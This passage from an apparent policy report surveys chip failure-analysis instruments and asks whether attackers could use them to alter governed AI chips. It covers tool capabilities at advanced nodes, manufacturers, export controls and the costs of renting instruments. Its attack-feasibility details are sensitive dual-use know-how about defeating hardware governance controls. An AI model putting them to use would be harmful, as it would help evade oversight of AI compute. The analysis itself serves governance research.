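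In a dual-beam system, the SEM can also image the sample without eroding it, as the ion beam would. The most demanding routine job for these instruments is cutting the very thin slices used in transmission electron microscopes. The proceedings of ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025) include work on automating this cutting for 3 nm transistors. The sliced chip will never run again, so this technique can help someone read a design but not change it.

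An SEM resolves details of about a nanometre, which is enough for any current chip, but imaging a whole layer is slow because the microscope builds the picture one point at a time. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so one layer needs about 33 trillion points if they are 5 nm apart, close enough to fit three across the thinnest wire. At ten million points a second, a single microscope would take 38 days. Higher layers are faster to image because their wires are wider. Several microscopes can share the work, but their images then have to line up with one another to within a few nanometres.

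An attacker who knows where to look needs much less time, because one square millimetre of one layer takes little more than an hour at the same speed. Commercial firms such as TechInsights and Texplained do reconstruct complete circuits, but *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as very time-consuming and expensive. Better methods of stripping layers would save some of that time. A paper from the 2025 symposium, by the instrument maker Fischione, is about removing layers evenly over large areas, and its title names both failure analysis and reverse engineering as purposes.

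### Nanoprobers

On a 3 nm chip, the transistor contacts that a nanoprober must touch are about 48 nm apart, so its needles must be very sharp and stay still to within a few nanometres while an SEM images them.

This tool has the clearest record on the newest nodes. ASM International's *50th International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2024) includes a paper on finding leaking gates in a 3 nm device. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026) covers three cases on 2 nm circuits: the circuitry around a block of memory, a chain of 100 inverters, and a frequency divider. In each case, the engineers used the faint light that faulty transistors give off to find the rough area, then probed the lowest metal layer and single transistors until they found the failing spot.

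Thermo Fisher Scientific says that most nanoprobers already in laboratories lack the precision, or a good enough SEM, for current logic chips. The company has a commercial interest in replacing them, but the claim is plausible because a needle that lands safely on contacts 90 nm apart may well bridge two contacts that are 48 nm apart.

Nanoprobing also has trouble with intermittent faults. *ISTFA 2025 Nanoprobing and Scanning Probe Microscopy User Group* (2026), in the failure-analysis trade magazine EDFA, describes a user meeting where specialists discussed very fast electrical measurements to capture these faults as they occur. The more basic limit for an attacker is that the wiring above the contacts must be removed before the needles can reach them. By then the chip no longer works, and any data held only in working memory is lost.

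### Laser probing

Laser probing works on a chip that is running. When a transistor switches, the density of charge in it changes, and so does the amount of laser light it absorbs. The change in reflected power is only a few microwatts, so the instrument repeats the test millions of times and averages the results.

A laser spot cannot be much smaller than the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. With the usual 1,064 nm infrared laser and an aperture of 2.9, close to the best available, the limit is about 180 nm. On a 7 nm chip, Ravikumar and colleagues studied a block of logic 670 nm by 480 nm that held more than 40 transistors. The spot always covered several transistors, so their signals mixed.

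For years the field expected optical probing to become unworkable. Rahman, Ganguly and colleagues (2015), in *Optical Fault Isolation and Nanoprobing Techniques for the 10 nm Technology Node*, reported promising results on Intel test chips but wrote that the 7 nm node would need better tools. A shorter wavelength is the obvious improvement. Eiles and Pardy (2016), also at Intel, used visible light at 577 nm in *Visible Laser Probing (VLP) with GaP Solid Immersion Lens* and reached a resolution of 110 nm, roughly twice as fine as infrared. But silicon absorbs visible light, so engineers have to grind the chip to less than 5 micrometres thick, which EDFA calls highly challenging and risky. Thermo Fisher Scientific now sells probing systems for 10 nm and below that use 785 nm light, which requires silicon about 5 micrometres thick.

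Ravikumar and colleagues kept the infrared laser and improved the analysis. They took readings at 23 points across a block, 32 nm apart. From the known layout and the known test, they calculated the signal that each possible laser position should produce, and matched these to the measured signals. This located the laser to within 10 nm at the best positions, and to within 16 or 34 nm where neighbouring transistors switched too similarly. They then calculated and subtracted the neighbours' contribution. The correlation between the result and the expected signal was 97 and 90 per cent for two larger targets. For the smallest, a pair of gates about 10 nm wide, it was 59 per cent, which is noisy but still usable. They also used the method to find a real fault in a processor.

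An engineer who has the design files can therefore reach single gates at 7 nm. Engineers have since applied the same approach to newer nodes, with more effort. *CAD Alignment Methodologies for Accurate and Reliable Optical Fault Isolation* (2025), by engineers at Nvidia, describes ways to line up the laser image with the layout on 3 nm chips. It reports that the loss of productivity, already noticeable at 5 nm, is significantly worse at 3 nm.

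Attackers usually don't have a chip's layout. Krachenfels and colleagues extracted keys without knowing the layout or where the keys were stored. They used lasers to photograph which transistors were conducting in a chip's memory, and trained image-recognition software on chips whose keys they had set themselves. The software then read unknown keys from other chips of the same type. The researchers tested chips from the 180, 60 and 20 nm nodes.

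This method would be much harder to use at 5 nm than at 20 nm. A stored 1 and a stored 0 differ in which transistors of a memory cell conduct, so the image has to distinguish one part of the cell from another. TSMC's densest 5 nm memory cell covers about 21,000 square nanometres, but the infrared spot that Ravikumar and colleagues used covers more than 25,000, so a 1 and a 0 would look much more alike. The attack may still be possible on some 5 nm chips, because visible light would help and designers often store keys in larger cells, but nobody appears to have published such an attack.

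On coming nodes, manufacturers will move the power wiring to the back of the chip, where it will completely block the laser used for probing. Electron-beam probing is the likely replacement. Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Die Level Fault Isolation*, applied it to a device from TSMC's A16 process, the generation after 2 nm. Electron-beam probing needs a direct line of sight to the circuit, so engineers must first cut access holes with a FIB.

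### The tools compared

The nodes below are the smallest with published success, and most of that success belongs to engineers who had the design files.

| Tool | Task | Smallest demonstrated node | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium FIB | Circuit edit | Single-digit nodes, according to EAG Laboratories | Cuts 20 to 30 nm wide, and damage around them |
| Caesium FIB | Circuit edit | Intel 10 nm | Few published results |
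| Neon beam | Very narrow cuts | 14 nm, on a thin slice | Very slow |
| Helium beam | Fine imaging and milling | Thin films only | Gas bubbles and deep defects in thick samples |
| Plasma FIB | Stripping layers | 5 nm | Too blunt for single wires |
| Dual-beam system | Cutting thin slices for imaging | 3 nm | Destroys the chip |
| SEM | Imaging layers | 2 nm, over small areas | About 38 days for one fine layer of a whole H100 |
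| Nanoprober | Measuring single transistors | 2 nm | Works only on a stripped, dead chip |
| Laser probing | Reading signals in a running chip | 3 nm with the layout, 20 nm without it | Spot 110 to 180 nm wide |
| Electron-beam probing | Reading signals in a running chip | A16 | Needs a clear line of sight |

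## Why the tools follow the leading process node, and where they lag

Engineers were using nanoprobers on 2 nm circuits by 2026, within about a year of TSMC starting to make the circuits in volume. Chip manufacturers have a strong financial reason to want tools that keep up, because a new process loses money until they can see what is going wrong with it.

### How yield pays for new tools

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Processing a wafer costs about the same whatever the yield. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 to process and holds 60 chips the size of an H100. The manufacturer gets 18 working chips for about $1,100 each at a yield of 30 per cent, and 36 for about $560 each at 60 per cent. In a factory that processes 10,000 such wafers a month, each percentage point of yield adds 6,000 working chips to monthly output.

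Engineers raise the yield by finding the most common defects, identifying the manufacturing steps that cause them, and correcting those steps. Siemens, which sells diagnosis software to chip companies, says a product's commercial success depends on finding and removing these problems quickly. Engineers also analyze samples in bulk, and Kirby and Gu expect one transmission electron microscope to process 5 to 10 samples an hour.

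A manufacturer therefore needs instruments for its next node before it can sell many chips from that node, and it can afford to build them or to work with the companies that do. Electron-beam probing, which engineers had used widely on older chips, followed this course. *High Spatial and Energy Resolution Fault Isolation by Electron Beam Probing* (Joshi, Tong and colleagues, 2020) presents results from a new prober that Intel had built for itself. Thermo Fisher Scientific put a commercial one, the Meridian EX, on sale in October 2023. Fourteen Intel engineers and two Thermo Fisher employees wrote *E-Beaming Probing and E-beam-Assisted Devices Alteration (EADA) for Fault Isolation* (2024). The TSMC work on an A16 device also had a Thermo Fisher co-author.

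Once a toolmaker has paid to develop a tool, it gains from selling it to as many customers as it can. *Thermo Fisher Centrios Improves Semiconductor Circuit Editing* (2019) announced a circuit editor for nodes of 14 nm and above, which Thermo Fisher advertised as cost-effective and aimed partly at service laboratories. The company already had a more advanced model, the Taipan, for 7 to 5 nm. In June 2007, FEI, which Thermo Fisher later bought, had launched an editor for 65 nm and below.

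Industry roadmaps give toolmakers some warning of what they will need to build. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems forecasts how chips will change, and the Electronic Device Failure Analysis Society, part of ASM International, works out how those changes will affect failure analysis. In 2023 the society published summaries of its own roadmap. ASM International's column on fault isolation drew on the 2022 forecast and looked five years ahead. The committee behind it included engineers from AMD, Nvidia, Google, Qualcomm, Intel and Microsoft, so the requirements came largely from the toolmakers' customers.

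Some of those requirements have stopped getting tighter. According to the society's May 2023 summary, the smallest block that analysts must examine atom by atom is about 50 nm in each direction, and it should stay that size because transistors are growing taller as they get narrower. Other requirements were already unmet, since existing electron and ion beams could no longer resolve small features on the most advanced chips, according to the August summary.

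The yield argument is stronger for finding faults than for circuit edit. A manufacturer raises its yield by changing the process, not by repairing chips one at a time. Circuit edit serves a smaller market, mainly by saving chip designers the cost of trial masks. But changes in chip design are making fault-finding depend on the same ion-beam skills as circuit edit.

### Gate-all-around transistors, backside power and stacked dies

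In the transistors on an H100, the gate covers three sides of a thin, upright silicon fin. The fin joins the silicon beneath it, so a laser shining through the back of the chip can reach the channel, the part that carries the current. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and gate metal surrounds each one.

According to ASM International's November 2023 column, the metal completely hides the channels from light, though laser probing might still work through the regions at either end of them. The column predicts more trouble for methods that detect the faint glow of faulty transistors. Most of that light has a wavelength of at least 1,200 nm, which limits the resolution to about 240 nm, and lower operating voltages lengthen the wavelength further. Circuit edit mostly concerns wires, so the new transistor shape should affect it less.

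Backside power delivery is a more serious obstacle. Chips have traditionally had both signal and power wires above the transistors, where the power wires can take up a fifth of the space. In 2023 Ben Sell, a vice-president at Intel, described an alternative in which the manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wires, turns the wafer over, polishes away nearly all the silicon, and puts thick power wires on the newly exposed side. This leaves the transistors between two sets of metal layers, so a laser can no longer reach them from either side.

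It also becomes harder to cut into the chip from the back. In the August 2023 summary, Chuan Zhang of Nvidia wrote that, of the techniques covered, circuit edit was "expected to face the greatest challenge". Thermo Fisher had already advertised an editor to address this, which can open windows in the metal, in *Thermo Scientific Centrios HX Offers Precise Circuit Edit Solution for Fast Prototyping* (2022). But a window in the power wiring may leave nearby transistors short of current. That could be acceptable to an engineer who only needs the chip to complete a test, but less so to an attacker who wants it to run at several hundred watts for months.

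Backside power makes the signal-wire side of the chip easier to reach in one respect. An H100 sits with its wiring facing down into the package. James Chambers, a vice-president at Nvidia, shows in *Failure Analysis in the AI Era* that a chip with backside power sits the other way up, with the signal wires on top under a silicon support. Once that support is removed, an ion beam can reach the uppermost signal wires. But the short connections next to the transistors are still at the bottom of the stack, and metal now covers the back of the chip too. Security blocks like Petrie's would therefore be better hidden than on today's chips.

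Stacking dies (the separate pieces of silicon in a package) also hides circuits, because a laser or ion beam has to go through the upper die to reach the lower one. Intel (2025) has announced a version of its 18A process for base dies that carry other dies and have backside power. A designer could put a governed chip's meter or licence check in the base die, where an attacker would have to damage or remove the working processor to reach it.

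### What manufacturers have published

Intel had to solve the debugging problem early because it was the first to bring backside power to market. In 2023 it described a test chip called Blue Sky Creek, on which engineers found the errors that the designers had planted without telling them. Sell said that many techniques "had to be redeveloped" and that debugging was probably the hardest part of the project. TechPowerUp (2023) quoted Intel's conference abstract, which described the debugging times as "slightly higher but acceptable". Intel was promoting the technology to customers at the time. The test chip also used proven transistors from an earlier process, so it did not test gate-all-around and backside power together.

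Intel's 18A process, which Intel (2026) describes as ready for production, has both gate-all-around transistors and backside power delivery. In November 2025, a team of 24 Intel engineers presented *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery*. They reported that combining new probes, new ways of preparing samples and better electrical diagnosis makes it possible to improve yield on such chips.

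Companies are also trying to find faults without seeing the transistors. Goh and Wu (2025), in *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic*, ran a custom test on a 2 nm chip with backside power and used a thermal camera to trace a fault from the heat that came through the metal. They then stripped away the power wiring to reach the transistors. *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (2026) used a focused X-ray beam about 1.6 micrometres wide, which slightly disturbs the circuits it hits. The researchers moved the beam in small steps and compared the responses to trace a fault to particular cells in a chip's test circuitry. They could also disturb a base die through the dies above it, though this took longer. The beam can locate a region but is poorly suited to reading individual bits, because it covers hundreds of transistors at once and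 the X-rays gradually slow the circuits down.

Chambers says fault isolation is being reinvented, after more than twenty years in which lasers worked well. He wants electron-beam probing to match and then beat the success rate and speed of laser methods, which suggests that it had not matched them yet. He also stresses how much the probing depends on circuit edit, since each access hole has to leave the test undisturbed. Manufacturers that want good yields on these chips will now have to pay for more precise ion-beam work, which would also help anyone trying to alter a governed chip.

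### How soon, and for whom

So far, manufacturers have found some way to examine each new kind of chip. It is much less certain whether an attacker could do the same soon after a chip comes out, at a reasonable price and outside a leading factory.

The instruments often arrive early. Instrument Business Outlook's *New Electrical Failure Analysis Workflow Solutions for Advanced IC Devices at ISTFA* covers the 2016 launch of a laser prober for chips below 10 nm, when factories had barely started making them. Thermo Fisher launched the Meridian EX more than two years before laptops with Intel's 18A chips went on sale. FEI's 2007 circuit editor, by contrast, came about a year and a half after Intel's first 65 nm processors. Cheaper tools seem to take longer. Intel was selling 14 nm chips in 2014, but Thermo Fisher's cost-effective circuit editor for that node came out in 2019. It competed with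 other mid-range machines, so five years is an upper estimate of the delay.

Outsiders gain the ability to take a chip apart sooner than the ability to work on a live one. In May 2026, TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* offered measurements of transistors from one of Intel's new laptop processors, a few months after its launch. That chip has both gate-all-around transistors and backside power. Three years earlier, the society's roadmap had warned that nanoprobing a single isolated transistor in a similar design might become impossible. TechInsights had an easier job than someone looking for a fault, because it could measure any typical transistor.

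Probing a live chip takes much more than a prober. ASM International lists the drawbacks of electron-beam probing as including extensive preparation, the need for a vacuum, heat removal, and the lack of a standard way to dock the instrument to the machine that tests the chip. Chambers shows the tester, circuit board and cooling system attached to the vacuum chamber, with much of that hardware still in development. Someone who bought a Meridian EX to attack an AI chip would have to assemble the other equipment, and the chip's maker doesn't publish its test procedures.

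These delays matter because governed chips are still years away. If on-chip metering takes as long to spread as the estimate Ansari cites, many of the chips that carry it will probably have backside power, and attacks that use lasers through the back of the chip will not work on them without changes. But AI chips stay in use for several years. Tools and methods that only Intel or TSMC has in the first year after a chip's launch may be on sale to service laboratories by the fourth, and the owner can keep a few chips until then.

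### Working without the design files

Companies working on their own chips achieved most of the successes above. They have the layout, which shows where each wire runs, and the list of connections between the circuits. They can also use test circuits inside the chip to load known values and read the results. Siemens's diagnosis software uses these test circuits to narrow down a fault before anyone opens the chip, and Goh and Wu needed a suitable test to make the faulty circuit heat up. Design data becomes more valuable as engineers lose direct views of the circuits, because they also need it to choose where to cut access holes, as in *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*.

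Chip companies can also design their chips to be easier to analyze. Engineers from AMD and Nvidia moderated a panel on the subject, ASM International's *Design for Analysis* (2026), at the field's main conference in October. Chambers asks for "signal risers", wires that bring a buried signal up to a layer where a beam can reach it. A riser would be just as useful to an attacker who found it. The designer of a governed chip could leave risers out of the security circuits, but those circuits would then be harder to debug.

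An outsider can sometimes make up for missing design files with calculation. In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020) extracted encryption keys from a 60 nm programmable chip, using a laser method that failure analysts had already published. One image was enough when they knew which memory elements held the key. Otherwise, they took several images at successive steps of the calculation and used software to find the key that fitted all of them, which they could do because the encryption method was public. A licence check would probably use a public signature method too, but its usage counter and the wires that stop the chip could be custom, in which case an attacker would have to reconstruct part of the layout to find them.

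Designers can make that reconstruction harder. In *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020), Tan, Karri and colleagues review several methods, including camouflage, which disguises what a circuit does. They list camouflage as protection against the chip's end user but not against the foundry that manufactures it. Logic locking, the method they study most closely, adds circuits that make the chip give wrong results without the right key. They list it as protection against the foundry too, which has the layout but not the key. They also found that researchers disagree about what a realistic attacker can do, which makes it hard to compare claims about how strong these defences are. Camouflage is little help once the design leaks, and a state that stole the layout and test files from a designer or foundry would get much of the insider's advantage without buying any instruments.

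## Who makes the equipment

A state that steals a chip's design files still needs instruments to attack the chip. A government can withhold only the instruments that leave its territory or come from companies within its legal reach, so the number and location of the makers matter. Outside China, about half a dozen companies lead in FIBs and electron microscopes, and an overlapping group makes probers. Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, sells nearly all of these tools.

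### Thermo Fisher and its competitors

Thermo Fisher is mainly a supplier of general laboratory goods. It entered this business in 2016 by buying FEI, which had recently bought DCG Systems, a Californian maker of laser probers, nanoprobers and circuit editors. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Focused ion beam scanning electron microscopy* now lists products from desktop SEMs to dual-beam systems, two circuit editors, two nanoprobers, several laser probers and the Meridian EX electron-beam prober. Customers worldwide have installed more than 2,000 of its dual-beam systems. In November 2026 the company announced several installations of the Optis, another dual-beam system, according to AZoM's *Thermo Fisher Scientific Continues Semiconductor Lab-to-Fab Innovation with Multiple Installations* (2026).

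MarketsandMarkets' *Focused Ion Beam Market*, the public summary of a paid report, lists Zeiss and Raith of Germany, Hitachi and JEOL of Japan, and Tescan of Czechia among the other leading companies. Zeiss, Hitachi, JEOL and Tescan sell both SEMs and dual-beam systems, while Raith concentrates on instruments that draw fine patterns on research samples. The summary also includes Eurofins, which mostly runs testing laboratories, so it is a rough guide to which companies make the equipment.

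Reliable market shares are hard to find outside paid reports. MarketsandMarkets estimates FIB sales at $1.3 billion in 2023 and expects $1.8 billion by 2028. The free summary of DIResearch's *Global FIB-SEM System Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) replaces the size of the market and China's share of it with "XX". Thermo Fisher's accounts combine microscopes with other analytical instruments. The company calls itself the industry leader in dual-beam systems, which is plausible given how many it has sold, but no public figure shows how far ahead it is.

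The size of the market affects how hard companies would fight a restriction. Thermo Fisher's revenue is more than $40 billion a year (Roos, *Thermo Fisher Scientific expands Eindhoven facility*). Even if it made every FIB in the world, FIB sales would make up only about 3 per cent of that. Tescan, which sells little besides microscopes and related instruments, has much more to lose from a ban on sales to China.

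### Where the factories are

Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Quality and Regulatory Program* (2019) lists three sites where the company designs and manufactures FIBs and electron microscopes: Hillsboro in Oregon, Eindhoven in the Netherlands and Brno in Czechia. According to Roos, the Eindhoven site works on high-end transmission electron microscopes, which cannot edit a chip. Most of the company's FIBs therefore probably come from Hillsboro and Brno, though it is unclear which of the two builds the circuit editors.

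Brno, a city of about 400,000 people, makes a third of the world's electron microscopes, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *New Center for Electron Microscopy in Brno opens its doors* (2025). The physicist Armin Delong helped found the industry there in the 1950s. Tescan is also based in Brno. Five people who had left Tesla Brno, an older manufacturer, started the company in 1991, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *TESCAN celebrated 30 year anniversary*. CzechTrade's *American company Thermo Fisher is expanding its presence in the Czech Republic* describes a new Thermo Fisher site in Brno, due in the second half of 2026, with 60,000 square metres of space for around 2,200 employees. It would double the company's research capacity in the country.

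The American investment firm Carlyle bought Tescan in January 2023, according to Private Equity Wire's *Carlyle to sell Tescan to Shimadzu*. The Japanese instrument maker Shimadzu completed its purchase of the company in July 2026 for $711 million (Shimadzu, 2026). Tescan still makes its microscopes in Brno and exports them from there, so controlling those exports remains mainly the Czech government's responsibility.

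Customs statistics are a rough check on this picture. According to the trade database OEC, world exports of non-optical microscopes were worth $3.43 billion in 2022. The category includes microscopes for biology, equipment for studying crystals, and parts, so it is much broader than failure analysis. Five countries accounted for 78 per cent of these exports. The figures below for sales to China come from OEC's pages on Chinese imports and American exports.

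| Exporter, 2022 | Exports to all countries | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | $798 million | $127 million |
| Netherlands | $716 million | $207 million |
| Japan | $478 million | $144 million |
| Germany | $365 million | $47 million |
| United States | $313 million | $41 million |

China was the largest importer, at $762 million, and only about 5 per cent of that came directly from the United States. Britain sold China $74 million, more than Germany did, probably because Zeiss has long built some of its SEMs near Cambridge. An American restriction that covered only goods shipped from America would therefore have missed nearly all of these imports.

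The Dutch export figure overstates what Dutch factories make. In 2023 the Netherlands exported $848 million of these goods but also imported $448 million, of which $273 million came from Czechia. Some instruments are probably counted in both countries' exports because they pass through the Netherlands on the way to the customer. Total Czech exports grew to $985 million that year, and Czech exports to China nearly doubled, to $247 million.

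### Tools with one maker and tools with many

Basic imaging equipment is the most widely available. At least five companies sell both dual-beam systems and SEMs with enough resolution to image any current chip. If one government stopped its companies from selling them, companies in other countries could probably supply the same customers within a year or so.

Thermo Fisher's Centrios HX appears to be the only complete circuit editor on general sale for nodes below 7 nm. The caesium beam from zeroK NanoTech, a small company in Maryland, was an add-on to an existing editor. Zeiss is the only company to have sold helium and neon ion microscopes in significant numbers, and it got the technology by buying ALIS, a start-up in Massachusetts.

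The Meridian EX seems to have no direct commercial rival in electron-beam probing, but a rich enough organisation can do without a supplier, as Intel did. The three established makers of laser-probing equipment are Thermo Fisher, Hamamatsu in Japan and Semicaps in Singapore.

Thermo Fisher and Hitachi sell complete nanoprobers. Two smaller companies, Kleindiek in Germany and Imina in Switzerland, make miniature manipulators that fit inside another company's SEM, so a laboratory can probe transistors without buying a dedicated machine. Laboratories therefore have alternatives to the two larger companies, though it is less certain that these manipulators can hold still enough for the contacts on a 3 nm chip.

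The concentration in circuit editors is also weaker than it looks, because Thermo Fisher builds its Centrios editor on the same platform as its Helios dual-beam systems. An editor adds better navigation, more accurate beam placement and a gentler beam that does less damage to nearby circuits. An attacker needs these on the lowest wiring layers of an H100. On the wider wires higher up, a skilled operator with a good general-purpose dual-beam might be enough, and universities around the world own those systems. A control on circuit editors alone would mainly protect governed chips whose designers had kept the security wiring short and in the lower layers, as Petrie proposes.

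### Critical parts

Every FIB or SEM has a source that emits the ions or electrons, a column of lenses that focuses them, detectors that pick up the signal and a stage that moves the sample. If only one or two companies made one of these parts, governments could apply a restriction there as well.

Stages and detectors have many suppliers, since other scientific instruments use similar ones. The large manufacturers mostly design their own columns. Tescan gets its ion columns from Orsay Physics, a French company that merged with it in 2013, so France has some control over those instruments as well.

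Electron and ion sources are more specialised. High-resolution electron microscopes mostly use a tungsten needle coated with zirconium oxide, which only a handful of companies make, including Denka in Japan and Thermo Fisher itself. Gallium ion sources are simpler, and laboratories have made them for decades. The newest ion beams have the fewest suppliers, with zeroK providing the caesium source and Zeiss the helium and neon source. Few laboratories use these newer beams for circuit edit, so withholding the sources would prevent a future improvement without reducing existing capability.

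World trade in parts and accessories for non-optical microscopes was $998 million in 2022, according to OEC, and the Netherlands, the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain supplied three quarters of it. The figures do not distinguish specialized parts, such as ion sources, from simple ones, such as metal brackets. These countries also make complete instruments, so restricting parts would need the cooperation of roughly the same governments as restricting the machines. The main advantage of restricting parts is that ion sources wear out, which gives suppliers some leverage over owners of instruments already sold.

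### The comparison with lithography

Lithography machines print the circuit patterns on a wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). The Dutch government can therefore block their export by itself. A manufacturer without them has to print its finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slower and wastes more chips.

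Every failure-analysis tool has at least a partial substitute. The Centrios HX and the Meridian EX come closest to being irreplaceable, because each has a single maker. A class-wide attack may need an instrument for only a few weeks, whereas a chip factory must run its lithography machines constantly for years.

Entering the ion-beam market is also far cheaper than entering the market for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. A standard extreme-ultraviolet machine costs roughly $200 million, and Shimadzu bought Tescan for about the price of four such machines. ASML spent decades on its technology and depends on mirrors that only Zeiss can make. A government that wanted its own supplier of ion-beam equipment would face a much smaller task, and Chinese companies are working on it.

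### How many governments would have to agree

The table counts the governments whose territory contains an established maker. It leaves out Chinese companies and the second-hand market.

| Tool | Established makers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit editor for the newest nodes | Thermo Fisher | United States, perhaps Czechia |
| Electron-beam prober | Thermo Fisher | United States, perhaps Czechia |
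| Laser prober | Thermo Fisher, Hamamatsu, Semicaps | United States, Japan, Singapore |
| Nanoprober | Thermo Fisher, Hitachi, and add-ons from Kleindiek and Imina | United States, Japan, Germany, Switzerland |
| FIB and dual-beam system | Thermo Fisher, Zeiss, Hitachi, JEOL, Tescan, Raith | United States, Czechia, Germany, Japan |
| SEM | Thermo Fisher, Zeiss, Hitachi, JEOL, Tescan | United States, Czechia, Germany, Japan, Britain |

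An agreement would therefore need at least four members to limit attempts to alter governed chips: the United States, Czechia, Germany and Japan. The Netherlands would probably have to join too, because Thermo Fisher could otherwise move production to Eindhoven. Controlling all the tools in the table would require seven governments, or eight with the Netherlands.

These governments mostly have the legal power to restrict exports. Allen and Goldston explain that the European Union cannot require its members to control semiconductor technology, but Article 9 of its export regulation lets each member restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The Netherlands cited that article in June 2023 when it restricted chip-making equipment, and Czechia could use it too. Japan restricted 23 kinds of equipment under a law from 1949. Acting through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international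 body that had not adopted the 2024 microscope controls, is slower. It needs the consent of members including Russia, and a new entry can take three years.

To block sales, a government has to refuse licences as well as require them. American officials generally presume they will deny licences to sell controlled chips to China. Reuters reported that Japan did not adopt that presumption in its equipment rules.

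The Czech Republic would lose the most from controls on exports to China. In 2023, a quarter of its exports in this category went there, and the industry employs thousands of people in one city. The United States, which has pressed hardest for controls, had much less direct trade at stake.

Controls that depended on four or five governments would also be delayed, because they would not take full effect until the slowest government began enforcing them. The Dutch and the Japanese announced their equipment controls in March 2023, but Japan began enforcing them in July and the Netherlands in September. Allen and Goldston cite a *Financial Times* analysis showing that Chinese imports of chip-making equipment reached $5 billion in June and July of that year, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022.

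A control that covers only exports can also push production abroad instead of stopping sales. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chemicals to South Korean chipmakers. According to a World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston, Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their subsidiaries in South Korea. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Analytical Instruments Group* lists Shanghai among the group's four largest sites, along with Brno, Hillsboro and Eindhoven. If the company or a competitor already does some assembly in China, restrictions on finished instruments would encourage it to do more there, unless the rules also covered parts and know-how.

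The United States can act without its allies' agreement through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. No ally has an equivalent power. In December 2024 the Commerce Department widened the rule to cover certain foreign chip-making equipment that contains any American-origin chip. Allen and Goldston note that this definition covers practically every chip in the world, since it includes chips made on American machines. Any modern microscope contains chips, so a similar rule could in principle cover instruments from Brno, Oberkochen or Tokyo. But American officials would depend on foreign companies to comply and foreign customs services to check, in countries whose governments had not agreed to the restriction.

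## Renting tools and hiring laboratories

An attacker may be able to rent an instrument instead of buying one. Many universities sell time on their microscopes and ion beams by the hour, and companies do failure analysis for customers. How much this helps an attacker depends on which tools are for hire, whether an operator comes with them, and what the owner asks about the job.

### Buying or renting

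A focused ion beam (FIB) system costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to keep it running, according to *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025). The security firm IOActive, where they work, has its own. Krachenfels and colleagues put a full laser-probing setup at about $1 million. A simpler setup, which reads some kinds of memory by warming the transistors with a laser, costs about $100,000.

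Makers of nanoprobers and circuit editors seldom publish prices, but a model for recent nodes probably costs more than $1 million, because a nanoprober needs a good SEM and a circuit editor needs a good FIB. At the low end of the market, basic probing stations, which hold needles under an optical microscope, are available second-hand. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* includes a photograph of the one his Cambridge group used.

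An attacker who needs a dual-beam system for only a few weeks can rent one for much less than it costs to buy. The University of Washington charges companies $286 an hour, so $500,000 would pay for about 1,750 hours, or ten months of 40-hour weeks.

Washington's rate is at the upper end in the United States, where NC State's *Pricing*, Virginia Tech's *Instrument Rates* (2025) and the University of Utah's *Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates* (2025) give comparable figures. Prices elsewhere come from the University of Victoria in Canada, the University of Göttingen and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, *Scale of charges*) in Germany, Umeå University (*UCEM user fees*, 2023) in Sweden, and Nanyang Technological University (NTU, *Facility Usage Charges*, 2026) in Singapore. The table shows the hourly commercial rate for a FIB or dual-beam system, except at NTU, where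 the figure is for other universities and companies have to ask for a quote.

| University | Date of price | Instrument alone | With an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | November 2025 | $286 | $461 |
| NC State | June 2026 | $263 | $447 |
| University of Utah | April 2026 | $144 | |
| Virginia Tech | September 2025 | $102 | $194 |
| University of Victoria | 2024 | C$180 | |
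| KIT | September 2025 | | €321 |
| University of Göttingen | Undated | | €200 |
| Umeå University | December 2023 | | 1,800 kronor |
| NTU | July 2026 | Not open to outsiders | S$389 |

An hour with an operator costs from a little under US$200 to about US$460. Washington charged companies US$200 for the machine at the start of 2025 and raised that rate by 43 per cent within the year. Utah and NTU charge half price at night.

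Most of these instruments are modern general-purpose dual-beam systems. NTU also rents out a plasma FIB, at S$434 an hour with an operator. But the lists from Washington, NC State, KIT, Göttingen and NTU include no circuit editor, dedicated nanoprober or laser prober. Göttingen comes closest, with small Kleindiek manipulators of a type that can turn an SEM into a simple nanoprober. Universities therefore mostly rent out tools for cutting and imaging. For laser work, an attacker would have to go to a failure-analysis laboratory, where a suitable microscope costs about $300 an hour with an operator, according to an estimate by Krachenfels and colleagues.

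Price would not stop a per-chip attack either, but the number of hours might. One-hour edits on 10,000 chips would cost about $4.6 million at Washington's rate with an operator, a small fraction of the price of 10,000 AI accelerators. But they would occupy one instrument during working hours for nearly five years, and the facility's other users would notice.

### What the owners ask

Some facilities train customers to run the instruments. Others, including NTU, accept outside customers only if staff operate the machine, so a member of staff sees the sample. NTU sets a two-hour minimum for FIB work and does not guarantee results, so the customer bears the risk of a failed job.

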